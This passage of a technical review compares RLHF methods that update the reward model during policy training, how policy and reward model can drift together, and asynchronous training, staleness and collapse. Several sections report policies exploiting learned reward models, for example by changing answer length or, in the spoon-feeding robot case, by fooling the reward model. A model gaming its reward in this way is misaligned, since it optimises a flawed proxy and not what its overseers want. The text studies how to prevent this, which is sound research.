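Here γ measures how closely the hidden-state information matches that of an ideal answer, "shift" is how far the policy's answers have moved from the original ones, and C and L are constants. An ordinary reward model has the same bound with γ = 0. The hidden states reduce only the first term, not the shift term, so the theorem doesn't show that R2M handles a changing policy better, although the experiments suggest it might.

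### SAVE: a dividing line between good and bad answers

SAVE, the method of Wang and colleagues, updates the reward model before the policy. The reward model has an extra output, the value head, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers per prompt. Those that score above the predicted average count as good and those below it as bad.
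2. The reward model trains to move the good answers further above the line and the bad ones further below it. The value head then trains to predict the new average.
3. The updated reward model scores the same answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

SAVE avoids a problem with how R2M chooses pairs. In one example, the policy was asked for the topic of a passage and gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography", which scored 7.47, and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.72. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would teach the reward model to prefer the second, even though both are correct. SAVE counted both as good because they scored above its dividing line of 5.38.

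SAVE also ignores answers too close to the line. At the start of training, an answer must be at least 1.1 points away to get a label. By the paper's formula, this margin shrinks to zero halfway through training, after which even the most doubtful answers can get one.

SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and to 76.7% with a weaker 3-billion-parameter policy. Extra training on existing preference pairs gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave about 76%. On PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human choices, SAVE scored 68.6% and 67.5% with the two policies, compared with 68.4% for the original reward model, so most of the improvement was on other kinds of questions.

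A reward model that labels its own training data can be sensitive to small details. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted average with the actual average of the 16 scores, the reward model's accuracy fell to about 69%. This is surprising because the value head learns to predict that same average.

The larger policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with a frozen reward model, 52.0% with R2M and 53.3% with SAVE. A fresh policy trained with SAVE's finished reward model reached 54.2%, which suggests that SAVE helps mainly by producing a better reward model, not by updating it in step with the policy. In several Atari games and with Half-Cheetah, by contrast, new agents learned poorly from a finished reward model.

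### Can the two models drift together?

The main objection to these methods is that the reward model can adapt to the policy's mistakes instead of correcting them. Suppose the reward model slightly favours long answers. The policy then writes longer answers, and the reward model labels them as better because it scores them highest. After training on those labels, the reward model favours length even more. A frozen reward model would have the same bias, but it wouldn't grow.

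Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studied an extreme case in which a language model earns reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. If six of its ten answers to a problem are the same number, training makes that number more common until all ten agree, which helps only if the number is right. Ding describes how such training improves reasoning at first but eventually collapses. Accuracy falls while the reward is near its maximum, and the model often ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Because the reward changes with the policy, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) frames this as a question of which stable end points exist and which of them training reaches.

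Correct labels don't always prevent drift. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one set of weights to write programs and to judge and repair them, using labels obtained by running the programs. The pass rate rose on the training problems but fell from 79.6% to 77.4% on a separate benchmark. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 34 times that of a model trained only to write programs, at the same stage of training. The drop in pass rate was about four of 164 problems in a single run, so it could be chance. Cooper, Mutual-Taught, R2M and SAVE keep the policy and the reward model in separate networks, which may protect them from this kind of drift.

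One remedy is to keep some real data in every update. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, cites a bound for models that train on their own outputs. If a fraction α of the data in each round is real, the total shift after t rounds is at most proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)^t) / α

With 10% real data, this never exceeds 10. As α approaches zero, it approaches t, which is 100 after 100 rounds. The bound wasn't derived for a reward model and a policy that train each other, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Sengupta also points out that losing a guarantee doesn't mean training will fail.

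Cooper best addresses the objection, because a reference answer stays correct however much the policy and reward model change. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that uses a fixed set of human demonstrations. A policy trained on a frozen reward learned to score higher by changing the length of its answers. Refitting the reward during training to distinguish the policy's latest answers from the demonstrations suppressed this behavior without new human labels. Both methods need suitable reference material, which many tasks don't have.

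Held-out benchmarks are a weaker answer, since the spoon-feeding robot's reward model also did well on test comparisons. Hong and colleagues cite their reward model's steady accuracy of about 89.7% as evidence that the updates were stable, but the frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate and the policy still exploited it.

Updating the reward model can work better than freezing it, but most of the comparisons that show this used short runs. R2M's tests lasted about 100 policy steps for chat and 120 for summaries, and SAVE's lasted 320. A slow drift might take longer to show. Shi and colleagues warn that Mutual-Taught may overoptimise if its rounds continue without limit.

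Language models also judged the chat results, and any bias they share with the reward model would inflate the gains. The size of the benefit is uncertain too. R2M raised length-adjusted win rates by about 3 to 6 points in its developers' tests, but by only 0.3 and 1.1 points in tests by Wang and colleagues, who used different reward models and a different judge.

These experiments provide good evidence against a rapid collapse but little evidence about slow drift. A small number of new human labels could help detect slow drift. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on a method that compares machine labels with trusted labels on the same examples, estimates the machine labels' bias and corrects for it. For example, if machine labels favor the longer answer in 70% of pairs and human labels favor it in 60%, the estimated bias is 10 percentage points. The trusted labels would have to cover recent answers,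 since the bias can change with the policy. *EvoRS* (2026) instead diagnoses problems in the policy's latest answers and tests each proposed change to the reward system.

### The extra computing

SAVE gives the clearest figures for the added time and memory. Training took 29 hours instead of 26, and peak GPU memory was 62 GB instead of 50. The extra three hours come to about 34 seconds per step over 320 steps. The increase is small because the reward model trains on answers the policy generates anyway.

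The R2M paper describes the method's overhead as negligible. The policy already computes the hidden states during its normal update, and training changes only the reward model's scoring layer and the part that processes those states.

Cooper has to update the whole reward model and generate a wrong answer for each usable problem, sometimes trying again if the first attempt fails the check. Hong and colleagues list the computation needed to train both models as a limitation but give no figure. Mutual-Taught adds no work to individual policy steps because it trains its reward model between rounds, but each round needs new answers from both the old and new policies.

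## Does running the parts at the same time save wall-clock time?

Overlapping human labelling with the agent's training saves time, but often only a little, because one job usually takes much longer than the other. In the Atari systems, training the agent was the slower job. The large speed-ups in recent work on language models come instead from having the policy generate new text while it trains on older text, with the reward model fixed.

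### Sum against maximum

A training cycle consists of collecting clips, labelling them, training the reward model and training the policy. Running these jobs at the same time instead of one after another shortens a cycle from the sum of their times to the time of the slowest job.

Suppose each of the four jobs takes 10 minutes. A cycle takes 40 minutes if the jobs run one after another and 10 minutes if they run at the same time. Now suppose policy training takes 37 minutes and the other three jobs take one minute each. Running them one after another still takes 40 minutes, but running them at the same time takes 37, a saving of only 7.5%.

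Jobs also have to use different resources, or they slow each other down. A person and a computer can work at the same time without conflict, but two networks on one processor compete for computing time. Christiano and colleagues ran their Atari experiments on a machine with 16 CPUs and a single GPU, so the agent and the reward model probably shared that GPU. Training both at once kept the GPU busier, but each network would have trained faster alone.

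### The Atari runs

A 2017 Atari run took about a day of training and about five hours of labelling. Doing these one after the other would take about 29 hours, and doing them at the same time would take about 24, so overlap saves at most about five hours, or 17%. The real saving is a little smaller, because the first 500 labels (about half an hour's work) have to come before the agent starts learning on either schedule.

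This assumes that someone is always ready to label. Suppose instead that the labellers work from nine to five, and the synchronous loop needs them so often that the agent can't train overnight. A synchronous run that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday finishes at 2 p.m. on Thursday, after 77 hours. An asynchronous run finishes on Tuesday morning, after 24 hours. But it trains without new labels for 16 of those hours, or about 33 million of its 50 million steps, so the two runs may not produce equally good agents.

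Longer turns recover much of the lost time. If people label for two and a half hours each morning and the agent then trains for 12 hours, the synchronous run finishes late on Tuesday evening, after 38.5 hours. But the reward model then stays fixed for 25 million steps at a time.

These calculations leave out the time spent training the reward model, which in 2017 continued all day alongside the agent's training. A synchronous loop that alternated between the two could have needed up to another 24 hours to do the same amount of reward-model training. The true figure would be lower, since each network would have had the GPU to itself, and the designers might have chosen to train the reward model less. Still, asynchronous training in 2017 could have saved well over five hours in total.

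In the 2018 loop of Ibarz and colleagues, training the agent took roughly 250 hours, and providing the 6,800 labels took about nine. Running the two at the same time could therefore save at most nine hours out of 259, or 3.5%. The expert demonstrations add 12 to 84 minutes of human time, depending on the game, and can't overlap with the agent's training because the agent learns from them first.

All of these figures are calculated, not measured. Neither team timed its system on both schedules, and none of the other work discussed here compares the wall-clock time of asynchronous and synchronous reward model training with everything else equal. The lengths of the 2017 and 2018 runs don't show whether the schedule saved time either, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and ran at very different speeds.

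### What an idle hour costs

In 2017, the machine cost about a dollar an hour, so keeping it running through the whole 77-hour schedule would have added only about $50 to the $61 bill for computing and labour.

Idle time is far more expensive for large language models. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that trains a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, one idle hour would cost about $2,000, enough to pay about 280 labellers the minimum wage for that hour. Freezing the reward model avoids pausing the cluster while people compare answers, because they can finish labelling before the run starts and the cluster can do other work in the meantime.

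### Writing new answers while training on old ones

With the labelling done in advance, the main jobs left in the loop are writing answers and updating the policy. Writing is slow because a language model produces one token at a time. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, reports that writing takes 50 to 80% of the time per training step. The longest 1% of answers in the paper's data are more than ten times as long as the median, and in a synchronous system most of the GPUs end up waiting for them.

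Asynchronous generation runs text generation and training at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with a delay of one update and a frozen reward model. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy for summarizing Reddit posts trained 25% faster and reached the same quality.

That test changed the software and the division of GPUs as well as the schedule. The synchronous version used all four GPUs for both jobs and generated text with a slow software library. The asynchronous version generated text on one GPU with a much faster library. Two later tests better isolate the effect of the overlap, because both versions used the fast library and the same division of GPUs. One trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, and the other trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school maths problems.

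| Seconds per training step | Chatbot | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 21 | 12.2 |
| Updating the policy | 33 | 12.8 |
| Sum of the two | 54 | 25.0 |
| Slower of the two | 33 | 12.8 |
| Measured time with overlap | 39 | 15.1 |

Perfect overlap would have saved 39% of the time on the chatbot and 49% on maths, but the measured step times give savings of about 28% and 40%. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the savings fell short because Python normally runs only one thread at a time and because training slows down while the program copies the new weights to the generating GPU.

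Asynchronous training did not reduce quality. GPT-4o rated the chatbot's answers above human-written ones 57.2% of the time with either schedule. On maths, the asynchronous model solved 52.6% of the test problems and the synchronous one solved 52.2%.

Running the parts at the same time cut wall-clock time by roughly 40% in both of the paper's runs, from 230 minutes to 142 for the chatbot and from 218 to 129 for maths. The paper's headline figures, 38% faster for the chatbot and 68% faster for maths, differ because the first is a reduction in time and the second is an increase in speed. The paper's appendix gives different times for the chatbot, 213 and 154 minutes, which match the 28% saving from the step times.

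In the same chatbot experiment, overlap saved a smaller share of the run when one job took up most of the time. The times above are for online DPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes two answers, the reward model picks the better one, and the update makes that answer more likely relative to the other. With PPO, which also has to train a critic, the run took 507 minutes when the jobs ran in turns and 446 when they overlapped. Overlap saved about an hour with either algorithm, which was 28% of the run with online DPO but only 12% with PPO.

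If one group of GPUs is still idle part of the time, it can do extra work. In the summarization test, training took twice as long as writing answers, so the researchers had the policy write four answers per prompt instead of two and trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The run then needed half as many steps and was 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. But the policy moved further from its starting point to reach the same quality, which is a drawback with a frozen reward model.

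### Where the biggest speed-ups come from

Dividing a fixed set of GPUs between two jobs doesn't by itself save time. Suppose writing and training each take 30 seconds on 100 GPUs, so a step that runs one after the other takes 60 seconds. If both run at the same time on 50 GPUs each, each job takes twice as long, so the step still takes 60 seconds.

In the chatbot and maths tests above, the synchronous version left one group of GPUs idle while the other worked, so running the parts at the same time could put the idle GPUs to use. A synchronous system that uses every GPU for both jobs has less of this idle time, so an asynchronous system has to be faster for other reasons, such as spending less time waiting for long answers or arranging each group of GPUs to suit its own job.

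Wu and colleagues prove that an asynchronous system can always be faster than a synchronous one on the same number of GPUs, under mild assumptions about memory and batch size. They argue that a GPU that does only one job needs less memory, so each copy of the model can occupy fewer GPUs, and larger batches can use the hardware more efficiently.

Their measurements show how much this matters. A training step became 2.5 times as fast for a model with 8 billion parameters, 4 times as fast at 70 billion and 10.7 times as fast at 405 billion. The largest model improved in stages:

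| System for the 405-billion-parameter model | GPUs per copy, training | GPUs per copy, writing | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 64 | 64 | 635.8 |
| Asynchronous | 32 | 32 | 240.8 |
| Asynchronous | 16 | 16 | 100.5 |
| Asynchronous, with less precise numbers for writing | 16 | 8 | 59.5 |

Reducing the number of GPUs per copy from 32 to 16 more than halved the time, even though both versions were asynchronous. The 10.7-fold gain therefore comes mainly from the more flexible layout that separate groups allow. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models' quality only at 8 billion parameters, where the synchronous and asynchronous schedules gave similar maths scores.

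DORA handles long answers by keeping several versions of the policy writing at once, so an old version can finish its long answers while the newest one starts on new prompts. Dropping the unfinished answers would be simpler, but it would bias training towards short ones. In tests on 128 GPUs or fewer, DORA made the writing stage up to 8.2 times as fast, but the whole system processed text only up to 2.12 times as fast. This gap is to be expected, since if writing takes 60% of a step and becomes 8.2 times as fast, the step still takes 47% of its former time. Hu and colleagues also report that DORA made writing up to 6.2 times as fast on 4,096 processors in production, but they give no figure for the whole step there.

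### Why old samples can make training collapse

Asynchronous generation always causes some policy staleness. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that learning from batches up to one update old worked about as well as learning only from fresh ones, but quality fell as the delay grew. Old answers harmed online DPO less than PPO, and larger policies less than smaller ones, but using a larger reward model didn't reduce the harm.

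The standard correction is the importance weight, the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound, and a single answer can dominate a batch. For a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 21,000 (1.01^1,000) if the current policy is 1% more likely to write each token, and about 0.00004 if it is 1% less likely.

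In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size of 16 equally weighted answers is 16. If one answer has a weight of 20 and the other 15 each have a weight of 1, it is 35² / 415, or about 3, so the update is about as noisy as one based on three answers. When the researchers trained a model on maths with answers up to ten updates old, the effective sample size dropped sharply first. The policy then moved sharply away from the version that was writing the answers, and accuracy fell.

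Limiting how large any one weight can get delays the collapse but doesn't always prevent it. Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, caps the weights at 8 and adds two other measures:

- It lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. If the value drops from 16 to 3, the learning rate is multiplied by the square root of 3/16, or about 0.43.
- It changes the baseline, the reward level that counts as neutral. The new baseline gives the most influence to answers with large weights and large gradients, which are the ones that make an update noisy.

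With these measures, asynchronous training matched synchronous training on three tasks, all with checkable answers instead of a learned reward model.

| Task | Maximum delay in updates | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 143.2 | 89.6 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| Competition maths | 10 | 134.4 | 92.8 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
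| Harder maths with tool use | 2 | 420.2 | 168.9 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

The headline speed-up of 2.5 times comes from the last task. Its answers are long and include calls to outside tools, so a synchronous system spends much of its time waiting. The VCPO run was about 1.8 times as fast per step. The rest of the gain came from needing 220 training steps instead of the synchronous run's 300, a difference that might not appear in another run.

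VCPO stayed stable with answers up to 128 updates old, which leaves a useful safety margin. Huang and colleagues found that allowing a delay of more than ten updates brought no more speed, by which point neither side had to wait for the other.

### How the learning rate limits the delay

The number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness, because ten large updates move the policy further than ten small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates they made before copying the policy to the generator again. They used ordinary GRPO without extra corrections for staleness. The table shows the number of updates after which their two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, collapsed on maths problems. The results were the same for both models.

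| Updates between copies | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of its learning rate and interval. Every run with a product of 0.0000016 or less was stable, and every run in the table with a product of 0.0000032 or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore means roughly halving the learning rate to keep the run stable.

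Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the number of updates before collapse. A run that will collapse later can therefore easily look stable, especially since some of these runs improved at first. With 32 updates between copies, training at a learning rate of 0.0000001 collapsed after 320 updates, while training at 0.00000008 was still stable after about 1,400.

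The collapse times follow a very regular pattern, but they look neater than they are because the researchers could place each collapse only to the nearest copy of the policy. Most settings also had only one run. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested at only one interval, showed the same relation between learning rate and collapse time but lasted twice as long at each rate.

A longer delay can therefore add more wall-clock time than it saves. Copying weights less often reduces interruptions, but going from 8 updates between copies to 32 could require a learning rate a quarter as high. If progress per update falls in proportion, the run needs four times as many updates, which would cancel most of the speed-ups above. Corrections such as VCPO may allow a better trade-off, but Song and colleagues did not test any. There is also less reason to delay copying when it is fast. LlamaRL copies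 the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model in about two seconds.

### What carries over to a delayed reward model

Importance weights correct for which policy wrote an answer. They can't correct a wrong score.

Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. An outdated reward model scores the good answer correctly but gives the bad one 3. The old policy wrote the bad answer 10% of the time, and the current policy writes it 20% of the time. The importance weights are therefore 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, for the good answer and 0.2 / 0.1, or 2, for the bad one. The weighted average score of the old answers is

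0.9 × 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 1.4

This equals the average score the current policy's own answers would get, so the weights have fully corrected for the policy staleness. But the true average is only 0.8. The whole error of 0.6 comes from the reward model, and training will still make the bad answer more common.

If a newer reward model already exists, rescoring the old answers fixes the problem. Otherwise, someone has to label answers like the bad one. Importance weights can help a little at that stage. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* uses them to train the reward model more heavily on existing labels for answers that the current policy is likely to write. This doesn't help if no labelled answer resembles the new behaviour.

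The link between delay and learning rate probably carries over loosely. A policy that moves half as far between rounds of labelling should stay closer to the answers that people have judged. Limiting the delay also helps with both kinds of staleness. DORA limits how old the policy behind an answer can be, and Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 language-model system paused policy training if the labels fell too far behind. But the specific numbers don't carry over, because Song and colleagues' tasks had checkable answers, so training collapsed even though a fixed rule scored the answers.

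Speeding up policy training can also make reward staleness worse. If asynchronous generation doubles the number of policy updates per day and people label at the same rate as before, there are half as many new labels per update. The team then has to hire more labellers, accept a more outdated reward model, or pause policy training, which loses some of the time saved.
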